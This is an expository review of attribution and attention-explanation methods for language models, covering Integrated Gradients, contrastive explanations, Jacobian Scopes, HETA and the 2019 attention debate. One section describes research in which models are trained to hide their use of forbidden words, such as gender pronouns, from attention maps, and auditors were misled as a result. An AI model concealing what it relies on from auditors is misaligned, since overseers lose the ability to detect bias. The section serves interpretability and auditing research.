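The baseline can greatly change a score. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, a baseline of 0 gives a score of 1, a baseline of 1.5 gives 0, and a baseline of −1 gives 2. All three scores satisfy completeness, because each equals the change in output from its baseline to x = 2.

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture as the baseline, which is a valid input and contains no objects. For text, they recommend setting every embedding to zero. No text has such embeddings, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors, and that a vector of length zero therefore represents no importance.

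The points in between don't correspond to text either. Halfway along the path, the embedding of "black" has half its normal length, and no token in the vocabulary has that vector. Such inputs did not appear in training, but their gradients have the same weight in the average as gradients at points close to the real text. Nguyen notes that two variants, Discretized Integrated Gradients and Sequential Integrated Gradients, take other paths and give different scores.

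A path can also miss the region where an input matters. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that equals x₁ + x₂ − 2 when this is positive and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of (−1, −1) and an input of (0, 0), the function is flat along the whole path, so both inputs score 0. These scores are correct for this comparison, because the output is 0 at both ends of the path and there is no change to distribute, but the paper treats them as a failure of Integrated Gradients. The scores don't show how the output would respond to other changes, such as raising x₁ to 2.1, which would lift the output to 0.1.

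### "Le chien est noir"

A model that generates text raises a further difficulty, because its own earlier words are part of its input. Nguyen gives the example of a model that is asked to translate "The dog is black" into French and writes "Le chien est noir". To explain "noir", a user could score everything the model had read by then, including "Le chien est". Those three words are strong evidence that an adjective comes next, so they can receive most of the score. But a user who wants to know where the meaning of "noir" came from is looking for "black".

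Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating high scores on generated text as evidence that the prompt mattered little. Suppose a model summarises a document and invents a fact. The scores for the invented word fall mainly on the summary's own preceding words, and the user concludes that the document had nothing to do with the error. The scores don't support this conclusion, because they measure which text helped predict the next word, not which part of the document led to the error. This distinction affects whether the user should change how the model generates text or look for a misleading passage in the document.

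To prevent such confusion, Nguyen proposes that every attribution should come with an "Attribution Contract" that states five choices. Their initials spell SCOPE.

| Choice | Meaning | For "Le chien est noir" |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The number to explain | The logit, log-probability or probability of "noir" |
| Conditioning | What stays fixed | Nothing, or "Le chien est" |
| Output | The text to explain | "noir", or the whole French sentence |
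| Process | How the model generates | One token at a time, from left to right |
| Eligible features | What can receive a score | The whole input, or only the prompt |

When "Le chien est" is held fixed, the three words stay in the model's input and their embeddings keep their real values along the whole path, so their scores are exactly zero.

Nguyen measured the effect of these choices on OLMoE, an open model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. The model answered 120 questions from Natural Questions Open, a public question-answering dataset, in up to 16 tokens each. Nguyen then explained the logit of each answer token using Integrated Gradients with zero embeddings as the baseline.

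When every token was eligible, the formatting tokens of the chat template received 36% of the total absolute score, much of it on the start marker, a typical attention sink. The model's own generated tokens received 29%, the question 25%, and the system prompt (general instructions placed before the question) 10%. A user who looked only for the most strongly coloured text would find formatting first and the model's own words second.

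Nguyen then kept the generated tokens fixed and scored only the prompt. The ranking of the prompt tokens changed too. The rank correlation between the old and new rankings averaged 0.63, and about half of the top five tokens were different.

At first sight, excluding some tokens should leave the order of the others alone. An invented example shows why it doesn't. Suppose the logit of "noir" is

black × prefix + 0.7 × French

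where "prefix" stands for "Le chien est" and each of the three quantities is 0 at the baseline and 1 in the real input. "Black" matters only to the extent that the prefix has prepared a place for an adjective.

| | black | French | prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything eligible | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Prefix fixed | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |

If all three rise together, the slope for "black" equals the current value of the prefix, which averages 0.5 along the path. "Black" and the prefix then share the credit for their joint effect, and "French" ranks first. If the prefix is at full strength from the start, "black" gets all of that credit and ranks above "French". Both rows add up to 1.7, so we can't use completeness to choose between them.

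The scores in the second row still omit an indirect influence of the prompt, because they treat the prefix "Le chien est" as fixed even though the model wrote it in response to "The dog is". Including that influence would require passing credit back through the generated tokens. Making the whole French sentence the target partly fixes this, since "dog" then gets credit for "chien" and "black" for "noir".

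### Logit, log-probability and probability

The score to explain may look like a technicality, because the logit, the log-probability and the probability all describe the model's support for the same token. Their gradients are different, however. With z for the logit of "noir", p for its probability, and zᵥ and pᵥ for those of each token v in the vocabulary:

gradient of log p = ∇z − Σᵥ pᵥ ∇zᵥ

gradient of p = p × (gradient of log p)

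The first line subtracts the average effect on all candidates. An input word that raises every logit equally therefore gets a positive score for the logit of "noir" but zero for its log-probability, since it doesn't make "noir" any more likely.

In the second line, the factor p is the same for every input token, so a plain gradient ranks the tokens identically for the probability and the log-probability. Integrated Gradients doesn't, because p changes along the path. Points where "noir" is still very unlikely add almost nothing to the probability scores but count fully in the log-probability scores.

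In Nguyen's experiment, probability and log-probability agreed least, with an average rank correlation of 0.47 between their rankings of the prompt tokens. The correlation was 0.57 between logit and log-probability and 0.62 between logit and probability. A heatmap labelled "importance for the word noir" is therefore ambiguous even when every other setting is fixed, because the label does not specify the target.

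### Experts that switch along the path

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has many feedforward blocks, called experts, where an ordinary transformer layer has one. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token, selects the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs using weights based on those scores.

This design breaks completeness. As the embeddings grow from zero to their real values, the router's output changes, and at some point it replaces one expert with another. The two experts may compute different things, so the model's output can jump. Gradients miss this jump because they measure only the slope on either side of it.

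Suppose the output is x when x is below 1, where the first expert is active, and x + 0.5 from x = 1 onward, where the second is active. The output rises by 2.5 as x goes from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on both sides of the switch, so Integrated Gradients gives x a score of 2 and misses the jump of 0.5. Taking more steps doesn't help, because the slope is 1 at every step.

Nguyen compared two ways of handling this on 60 of the questions. In one, the router chose experts again at every point on the path. In the other, Nguyen froze the routing, so that each token used the same experts as for the real input, though their weights could still vary. Nguyen measured the completeness error, which is the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output, as a percentage of that change.

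With fresh routing, the median error was 56% at 20 steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200. With frozen routing, the median fell from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200, and at 200 steps the error was lower than with fresh routing on 57 of the 60 questions. A programming error is an unlikely explanation, because the same code was accurate to within 0.001% on a linear model, where Integrated Gradients should be exact. Shorter trials on two other mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral 8x7B, gave similar results.

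Freezing also changes what the scores explain. In the simple case, it would keep the second expert active down to x = 0, where the output would then be 0.5 instead of 0. The total change would be 2, which matches the score because the change no longer includes the jump of 0.5. Frozen scores thus describe how the input affected the output through the chosen experts and leave out its role in choosing them.

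Nguyen also tested Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model, which starts with a fully masked answer and fills it in over several rounds. The fill order stayed fixed during attribution. The model's completeness error mostly fell as the number of steps rose, from 26% at 128 steps to 18% at 256 in the base version. This fits the explanation that switching causes the problem, but the two models also differ in size, design and training data.

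The ranking can still be useful when the completeness error is large. In a deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring tokens first and tracks the fall in the target, the scores for OLMoE did better than random orders on 91% of targets. In the reverse test, which adds tokens back in order of score, they did better on 78%. The completeness error was only weakly related to the results, with rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.22.

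These findings are compatible because completeness concerns the sum of the scores, while a deletion test uses only their order. Even if the total misses a jump, "black" can still rank above "the". Beating a random order is easy, though, since a random order often starts with punctuation or formatting. A 2024 impossibility theorem on attribution does not strictly apply to these scores, because it assumes completeness and they violate it.

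Nguyen lists several limits. The shares of 29% and 25% come from short answers to factual questions, and the 120 questions are a small part of a set of 3,610. All results use Integrated Gradients, and most come from one model. The five choices help users state a question but don't help them decide which question to ask.

The shares would probably also change with the length of the answer, because in a longer answer the credit is divided among more generated tokens. The low rank correlations may be partly due to large numerical errors in the scores on OLMoE, and not only to the change in target. Repeating the comparison on a model without experts would help separate the two causes.

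### One token instead of another

Users often want to know something more specific than why the model wrote a word. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". When Yin and Neubig explained "barking" on its own, gradient times input gave the highest score to "from". That word matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it fits thousands of other verbs equally well.

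Yin and Neubig therefore explain the output for "barking" minus the output for an alternative, which they call the foil. The subtraction largely cancels the reasons common to both candidates, such as the need for "-ing". The word "dog" favours "barking" when the foil is "crying", and "stop" favours it when the foil is "walking", since people usually want to stop barking and not walking.

Gradients, gradient times input and removal all work with such a target, as does Integrated Gradients, which only needs a differentiable number. The contrast is the same whether it is computed from logits or log-probabilities, because converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from both tokens' logits.

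To test whether contrast leads to better explanations, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, only one of which is grammatical. They used simple rules to identify the word that determines which sentence is grammatical. One set of sentences has the same structure as "The key to the cabinets are". For example, in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", the verb must agree with "sketch", not "lights".

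They gave a method 1 point for ranking the deciding word first, ½ for ranking it second, ⅓ for third and so on. For sentences like the one about the sketch, gradient times input on GPT-2 averaged 0.37 without a foil, worse than the 0.49 for random scores. With the wrong verb form as the foil, it averaged 0.63.

Contrastive explanations did worse when the deciding word came directly before the predicted one, as "this" does in "Phillip was lifting this mouse", where the foil is "mice". On such sentences, the score for gradient times input fell from 0.98 without a foil to 0.51 with one. But a method that always favours the last word would get nearly full marks here for the wrong reason, so the 0.98 is weak evidence that the explanation without a foil was better.

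Strictly speaking, the test measures plausibility, because it assumes that GPT-2 relies on the grammatically relevant word. If GPT-2 had chosen "doesn't" for some other reason, a faithful explanation would have scored badly.

Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation. Gradient times input raised this to 64.0%, and its contrastive version to 65.6%. Removal scores raised it to 63.1%, and their contrastive version to 64.6%. Contrast therefore helped by about 1.5 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.05, which is the usual threshold. The students' opinions changed more than their accuracy. They called ordinary removal scores useful 47% of the time and contrastive ones 65%.

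### Explaining the whole distribution

A foil helps when there is one obvious alternative. In translation or open-ended writing, many continuations may be about equally good, so choosing a single token to explain is arbitrary. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) therefore offers two targets that don't require choosing a token, along with an ordinary one that does.

All three start from y, the model's final vector after rescaling, which the unembedding matrix turns into logits. Liu and colleagues pick a direction v and measure how far a small change in an input token's embedding can move y in that direction:

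influence of token t = length of vᵀJₜ

Jₜ is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the slope of each number in y with respect to each number in the token's embedding. Computing the full matrix would take thousands of backward passes, but a single direction in y needs only one.

- Semantic Scope uses the unembedding vector of a chosen token as v. Its result is the gradient norm of that token's logit.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change in y alters the whole probability distribution the most.
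- Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself. Lengthening y multiplies all the logits by the same factor, which makes the distribution sharper, so the scores show which tokens affect the model's confidence.

Fisher Scope takes this indirect route because an ordinary gradient wouldn't work. The KL divergence, the usual measure of how much a distribution has changed, is zero before any change and can't go lower, so its slope there is zero for every token. Liu and colleagues instead use its curvature, which they can calculate from the probabilities and the unembedding matrix without another pass through the model.

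The paper illustrates Fisher Scope with a translation of Dante. Llama 3.2 3B was nearly certain when it predicted "world", and the influence on that prediction came mainly from the Italian word "mondo". The phrase "priegoti ch'a la mente altrui mi rechi" has no word-for-word English equivalent. There, the model spread its probability over several wordings, and the influence came from several Italian words.

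Liu and colleagues tested the scopes on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and translating from German. They replaced the most influential 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how much the log-probability of the correct token fell. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, the best scope did significantly better than the best older method.

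The gains were often small. For the last-word task, the average drop rose from 1.28 to 1.32 on Llama 3.2 1B and from 1.39 to 1.55 on Qwen2.5 3B. Of the other two comparisons, one was inconclusive, and Integrated Gradients did better in the other, translation with Gemma 3 4B, by 1.34 to 1.20. Picking the best scope separately for each combination also gives the new methods a slight advantage, because they had three entries and the older methods had two.

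Integrated Gradients did poorly overall in this test. With 20 steps, it was clearly better than gradient times input in only one of the 12 combinations and clearly worse in six. The largest gap was on Gemma 3 1B, where the drop for the last-word task was 0.69 with Integrated Gradients and 1.56 with gradient times input. Integrated Gradients solves the problem of min(x, 1), but averaging over unnatural inputs may introduce errors that outweigh the benefit. Twenty steps may also have been too few.

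Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope did well although they weren't given the token the test would measure. Liu and colleagues conclude that the tokens that move the whole distribution are mostly the ones its likely predictions depend on. But if methods that ignore the target can match those that use it, a good score on the test is weak evidence that a heatmap explains "barking" in particular.

All three scopes rely on slopes at the actual input, so they would still give x a score of 0 for min(x, 1) at x = 2. Their scores are lengths and have no sign. Liu and colleagues also found raised scores on early tokens in one of their examples, which they attributed to attention sinks.

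### Adding curvature and masking

Pramanik and colleagues' method, HETA, combines three quantities for each input token i:

score = attention share × (½ × curvature + ½ × masking effect)

The attention share resembles the value-weighted attention of Kobayashi and colleagues, but it is combined across layers. The shares of all tokens add up to 1. Curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes as the token's embedding changes. The masking effect is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token.

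Curvature can reveal an input that a gradient misses. For example, x² has a slope of 0 at x = 0 but a curvature of 2. Curvature doesn't help with min(x, 1) at x = 2, where the function is flat and the curvature is also 0. There, only masking would reveal that x matters. Because the attention share multiplies the rest of the score, a token with a share close to zero gets a score close to zero even if masking it changes the prediction completely.

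HETA's measured gain over Integrated Gradients depends heavily on the test. Pramanik and colleagues tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on a task that places distracting sentences between related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo". On Soft-NC, which perturbs the input according to the attribution scores and measures the shift in the model's predictions, HETA scored 10.3 and Integrated Gradients 1.87. On an ordinary deletion test, they scored 0.60 and 0.52 respectively. GiLOT, an earlier method for generative models, scored 0.59 on the same test, so HETA's lead over it was smaller than the reported variation of up to 0.04 between runs.

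Pramanik and colleagues also measure the share of the score that falls on the relevant passage minus the share that falls on an irrelevant one. HETA's scores are never negative and add up to 1, so this difference can't be higher than 1. But the paper reports 4.80 for GPT-J. Pramanik and colleagues must have calculated their numbers using some other definition, so the numbers are not evidence for the one they give.

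They also removed each part of HETA in turn and ran a deletion test on texts in which they had replaced the answer with a plausible alternative. Averaged over four models, the full method scored 0.63, compared with 0.53 without curvature, 0.49 without masking and 0.45 without the attention share. Curvature, which gives the method its name, contributed the least of the three and takes a lot of computation. A version that approximates the curvature and processes long texts in overlapping windows nearly halved the running time on GPT-J and lowered the ordinary deletion score only from 0.61 to 0.58.

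## The 2019 dispute over attention weights as explanations

HETA uses attention as one factor among several, but many earlier papers used attention weights alone. They drew the weights as a heatmap and treated the darkest words as the reasons for a prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) cite examples including models for healthcare and for assigning diagnostic codes to clinical notes. They also quote Li and others (2016), who wrote that "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models", and one of the two had made a similar claim himself in an earlier paper.

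Some researchers also used attention to audit models. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes one such audit, of classifiers that guess people's occupations from short biographies. The researchers who ran it looked at the attention on words such as "she" and "he" to check whether the classifiers relied on gender. If a model can rely on words that get little attention, an audit like this could miss the bias.

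### Small classifiers with one attention layer

Most of the experiments in the dispute used small recurrent classifiers. A typical one reads a text in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word, a vector that mixes the word with its context. A single attention layer then gives each state hₜ a weight αₜ, and the model computes

prediction = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ)

where θ is a learned vector and the function σ turns a number into a probability. The number inside the brackets splits exactly into one term per word, αₜ × (θ · hₜ). This is the same product of weight and push as in a single transformer head.

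Such a classifier has one set of attention weights per prediction and chooses from a few classes. Even the smallest Llama 3.1 model has 1,024 sets per prediction and chooses from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. Serrano and Smith (2019) acknowledge in *Is Attention Interpretable?* that models with many heads may behave differently, and that counting changed decisions is too coarse a test for a language model, where almost any edit might change the next word.

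Attention also plays a different role in transformers. A recurrent classifier moves information between words before the attention layer, whereas a transformer can move it between positions only through attention. Weights that a recurrent classifier could do without may therefore be essential in a transformer, so the 2019 results are a reason for caution about present models but don't show how those models behave.

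### Do attention weights agree with other scores?

Jain and Wallace used seven binary classification datasets, including film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge notes. They also tested question answering and a task that compares pairs of sentences. For each text, they ranked the words by attention weight and compared that ranking with two others. One was based on the absolute value of gradient times input, with the attention weights held fixed. The other was based on how much the output changed when they removed each word and reran the model.

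They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. It is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.40 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings.

| Dataset | Attention and gradient | Attention and removal | Attention and gradient, words processed separately |
|---|---|---|---|
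| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDb (full film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes (hospital notes) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Ranges show the averages for the two classes. The first two columns of results are for recurrent models, and the last is for a simpler model that processes each word without its context.

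Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network causes the weak agreement. A hidden state can hold information from the whole text, but the heatmap assigns its weight to a single word. The higher numbers in the last column fit this explanation, but they are partly a result of how the gradients are calculated. When each word is encoded separately and the attention weights are held fixed, a word's gradient contains its own attention weight as a factor, so doubling the weight doubles the gradient.

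A low correlation between attention and another ranking counts against attention only if the other ranking is a good measure of importance. Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients or removal as ground truth. Their better argument is that gradients and removal agreed with each other more than attention agreed with either, by 0.2 or more on average, on every task except the sentence-pair one.

Two measures can agree because they share a flaw. For example, gradients and word removal can both miss words when any one of them would be enough for the prediction. The survey *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reports that Neely and others compared attention with five attribution methods on a recurrent model and a small transformer. They found little agreement among any of the methods and concluded that agreement is a poor criterion.

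Kendall's τ also counts every pair of words equally. In a 179-word review, most pairs consist of two words that hardly matter, and their order may be noise. Jain and Wallace concede this but point out that such noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and removal. The experiment shows that a user can't substitute an attention heatmap for a gradient heatmap, but it can't show which of the two is wrong.

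### Different weights, same prediction

In their second experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. The model gave one film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with heavy attention on the word "waste". Randomly shuffling the weights among the words changed that probability by a median of only 0.006.

Jain and Wallace then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. For the same review, they found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste", and the predicted probability was still 0.01. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when the sets put weight on entirely different words. In most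 datasets, they found weights with a divergence close to the maximum for many texts. The main exception was hospital notes that the model had classified as showing diabetes, probably because a few specific words determined the prediction.

An example shows why such weights are easy to find. Suppose three words have pushes of 4, 2 and 0. Weights of ½, 0 and ½ give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0, 1 and 0, although the two sets put weight on different words. In a 179-word review, far more sets of weights can give the same output. Bibal and colleagues also describe work by Mohankumar and others, who found that the hidden states of such models are very similar. In the extreme case where every word has a push of 2, all possible weights give an output of 2.

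The tolerance makes the search even easier. For a review with a probability of 0.01, any probability from 0 to 0.02 counts as unchanged. The input to σ can therefore be any number below about −3.9, so the new weights could greatly strengthen the negative prediction and still pass.

### Removing the most attended items first

Serrano and Smith tested the model's own weights instead of looking for alternative ones. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic or predicted the rating of a review, with five or ten possible classes. Some applied attention to the words directly, and others had a final attention layer over whole sentences. Serrano and Smith set weights in that final layer to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1 and checked whether the predicted class changed.

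Removing one item usually did not change the predicted class. In the recurrent models with attention over sentences, neither removing the most heavily weighted sentence nor removing a random one changed the class in 84% to 90% of test texts. When only one of the two removals changed the class, it was usually the removal of the most heavily weighted sentence, so attention contained some information about importance.

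Serrano and Smith then removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the predicted class changed. With a good ranking, few removals should be enough. They compared ranking by attention weight with random ranking, ranking by the gradient with respect to each weight, and ranking by the product of gradient and weight.

The three-token head from the first section shows that changing the answer can take more removals when tokens are removed in order of attention than in order of the gradient or the product. If an output above zero means "yes", removing B alone changes the answer, because the output falls from 0.57 to −0.04. The gradient and the product both rank B first. Attention ranks A first, but removing A raises the output to 1.67, so the answer changes only after B is also removed.

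The attention order usually did better than the random order but often worse than the gradient order. Sixteen of the models first passed their words or sentences through an encoder. In ten of these, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient order did better on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In models without an encoder, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better.

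The comparison favours the gradient somewhat, because the gradient measures the effect of changing exactly the weights that the test sets to zero. The result still counts against attention, because a ranking that reliably found the decisive items would have been hard to beat. For some of the recurrent models, the predicted class of a typical text changed only after nearly every item had been removed, whichever ranking was used. A short list of highlighted words from any of these rankings would explain such a prediction poorly.

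### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights on two grounds. First, the component that computes attention weights is trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, so they never showed that a single trained model could produce all of them. Second, a prediction can have more than one explanation.

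Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. They began by training models that always gave every word the same attention weight. On two news datasets, F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, fell by less than 0.01. They dropped these datasets on the grounds that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The first two rows of the table show the results for the other four datasets.

| F1 | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
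|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent model, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Separate words, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Separate words, own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Separate words, weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Separate words, weights from an adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

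Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to measure how much attention weights vary by chance. The weights were similar across models on SST but differed a great deal on hospital notes for patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's success in finding different weights for those notes less surprising. This variation also weakens the case for the original heatmaps of those notes, because retraining the model could produce a different heatmap for the same prediction.

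For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter transferred the recurrent model's attention weights to a simple model that processes each word separately. On all four datasets, the simple model did better with these weights than with weights it learned itself. The recurrent model's attention weights therefore contain useful information about the texts.

The recurrent model reads the whole text before it assigns attention weights, so the weights can reveal its prediction without necessarily showing which words it relied on. For example, the model could give more weight to praise in reviews it classifies as positive and to criticism in the others. Bibal and colleagues describe related work by Bai and others, in which a model can learn to signal the class by attending to random tokens that the researchers add to every document.

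The last test addressed the first objection directly. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete model to match the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. The training loss was

(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention)

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on different attention. On IMDb, one such model reached an F1 of 0.905, slightly above the original, with an average divergence of 0.615 out of a possible 0.69. On the diabetes notes, a similar divergence of 0.646 lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.690. A single model with very different attention can therefore be just as accurate on some tasks, which supports part of Jain and Wallace's case.

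Wiegreffe and Pinter gave weights from adversarial models to the simple model, which sees each word separately. It did much worse with these than with the original weights on every dataset except anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention learns something meaningful that the adversarial weights lack. But an adversarial model may use hidden states at unimportant words to carry information from important ones. Its weights would then be useless to the simple model but would still correctly show which states the adversarial model used.

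### Does a second set of weights refute the first?

In the invented example with pushes of 4, 2 and 0, suppose the model used weights of ½, 0 and ½. Removing the first word leaves all the weight on the third, and the output falls from 2 to 0. The first word therefore mattered in this run, even though weights of 0, 1 and 0 would have given the same output. So finding another set of weights that gives the same output doesn't show that the weights the model used are a false account of the prediction.

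It does refute the stronger claim that the model reached its prediction only because it attended to these particular words. A user who sees "waste" highlighted may well draw that conclusion. Testing it requires changing the input or the weights and measuring the effect, because the heatmap doesn't show what the model would have predicted otherwise.

According to Bibal and colleagues, Grimsley and others object to any such intervention on attention weights because nobody can isolate the link between attention and output from the rest of the model. On their view, attention weights alone therefore can't be a causal explanation. Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights while holding the hidden states fixed, which shows how the rest of the calculation responds but leaves open whether any trained model would behave that way.

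### Hiding a word from the attention map

Pruthi and colleagues studied a more practical danger, that someone might train a model to conceal what it uses. They chose a set of forbidden words for each task and added a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = −λ log(1 − share of attention on the forbidden words)

With λ = 1, the penalty is 1.61 when these words get 80% of the attention and 0.01 when they get 1%. The model can avoid the penalty and still use the information in these words.

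In one task, the model had to identify a person's gender from a biography, and the forbidden words were the pronouns that had determined the correct labels. In another, it had to classify the sentiment of a film review followed by an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia, and every word of the review was forbidden. The table shows the results for BERT with λ = 1.

| Task | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary training: accuracy, attention on the words | With penalty: accuracy, attention on the words |
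|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 72.8% | 100%, 80.8% | 99.9%, below 0.001% |
| Physician or surgeon | 95.0% | 97.2%, 13.9% | 97.2%, below 0.001% |
| Film review | 50.4% | 90.8%, 59.0% | 90.6%, below 0.001% |

BERT must have used the reviews to judge them with 90.6% accuracy, because the Wikipedia sentences contain no opinion about the film. Yet the attention from BERT's classification token, averaged over heads, shows almost no weight on the reviews. Penalising the highest value in any head hid the use of the reviews about as well, so an auditor who checked every head would also have missed it.

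Pruthi and colleagues found two ways in which simpler models used information from words that received little attention. Recurrent models passed the information to neighbouring words before the attention layer. In the gender task, one of these models still got over 99% of cases right after the researchers set all attention on the pronouns to zero. A model that couldn't mix information between words made the pronouns' vectors longer instead. A vector of length 200 with a weight of 0.01 contributes as much as a vector of length 4 with a weight of 0.5.

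The deception sometimes reduced performance. Two of the simpler models lost much of their accuracy on the film reviews. In English-to-German translation, the penalty reduced attention on the matching source words from 20.6% to 1.1%, and the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, fell from 24.4 to 20.6.

Hiding words from the attention heatmaps also misled people. Three graduate students looked at heatmaps for a recurrent model that distinguished physicians from surgeons, and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They answered yes for 66% of predictions with ordinary attention and for none with the penalised model, although the penalised model also relied on gender and was about as accurate. They rated its heatmaps 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary ones.

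These results show that low attention on a word is not evidence that a model ignores it, unless one also knows how the developer trained the model. This matters most for audits, where the developer may have an interest in the outcome. The results don't show that ordinary attention maps are usually misleading, because an ordinary developer has no reason to add such a penalty.

### What counts as an explanation

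Some of the disagreement came from different uses of the word "explanation". Jain and Wallace wanted to know which words were responsible for a prediction, which is a question of faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that other researchers accept a plausible reason, even though it may not match the model's calculation. Experiments with altered weights can't settle whether attention is an explanation in that second sense, because only people can judge plausibility. The students' high trust in the deceptive heatmaps shows that people can find an explanation plausible even when it is unfaithful.

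Attention weights can also explain how a single head combines its inputs, or help describe a model's general behavior. Bibal and colleagues cite work that found attention heads in BERT that link verbs to their direct objects. This finding describes the heads across many sentences, but does not show whether they affected any one prediction.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue that the purpose of most papers in the dispute, stated or not, was to show a model's developer which input words mattered most to a prediction. They see no good reason to prefer attention for this purpose. Attribution methods usually follow the whole calculation from the input words to the output, while attention weights describe a single step, by which point information from different words may already have mixed. Gradients take one line of code and one backward pass,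 so convenience is a weak argument for attention. They also find it odd to judge attention by its agreement with gradients instead of using the gradients themselves.

Bibal and colleagues reply that developers already train attention to improve a model's performance, so it would be useful if the weights could also serve as explanations. They add that the dispute led researchers to design attention that more closely reflects the reasons for a model's predictions, for instance by making the hidden states less alike.

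A bigger weakness in Bastings and Filippova's argument is that a method can be designed for a purpose and still fail at it. They acknowledge that some attribution methods are unreliable, and they don't endorse any particular one. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes tests in which Adebayo and others replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, or trained the classifiers on random labels. Only two of the attribution methods they tested fully passed. The others produced similar-looking heatmaps for trained and untrained models, so a user couldn't have learned much about the model from them. Later work showed that the results of such checks also depend on the task, so they aren't conclusive.

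### Attention has no sign

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, compared attention and attribution methods on the narrower question of whether a score's sign correctly indicates how that part of the input affects the prediction. They removed or masked the part of the input with the highest absolute score, and called it a violation if the model's confidence in its prediction moved in the opposite direction to the one the sign implied.

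| Violations | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of its gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × absolute gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Attention weights are never negative, so a violation means that removing the most attended part made the model more confident. This happened for about three in ten Yelp reviews. Token A in the three-token head is an example. Attention weights don't indicate whether a part of the input raises or lowers the model's confidence, so the error is in reading a high weight as support for the output.

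Multiplying the weight by its gradient largely fixed the problem. In a single head, this product is the token's contribution to the output. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* reports that methods combining gradients and attention generally do better than attention alone.

Integrated Gradients gives signed scores, but it still had a violation rate of 4% on one image model and 23% on one text model. When Liu and colleagues added more layers to a model, most methods did worse, which is a reason for caution in applying them to much deeper language models.

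### Evidence from generative transformers

According to a survey by Bibal and colleagues, the case against attention as an explanation depends on the task. They cite experiments by Vashishth and others in which changing the weights had little effect on classifying single texts but made results much worse in translation and in tasks that compare two texts. Attention also agreed better with other measures of importance in translation and comparison tasks. Generative transformers resemble the models used for those tasks more, since they can't combine information from different tokens without attention.

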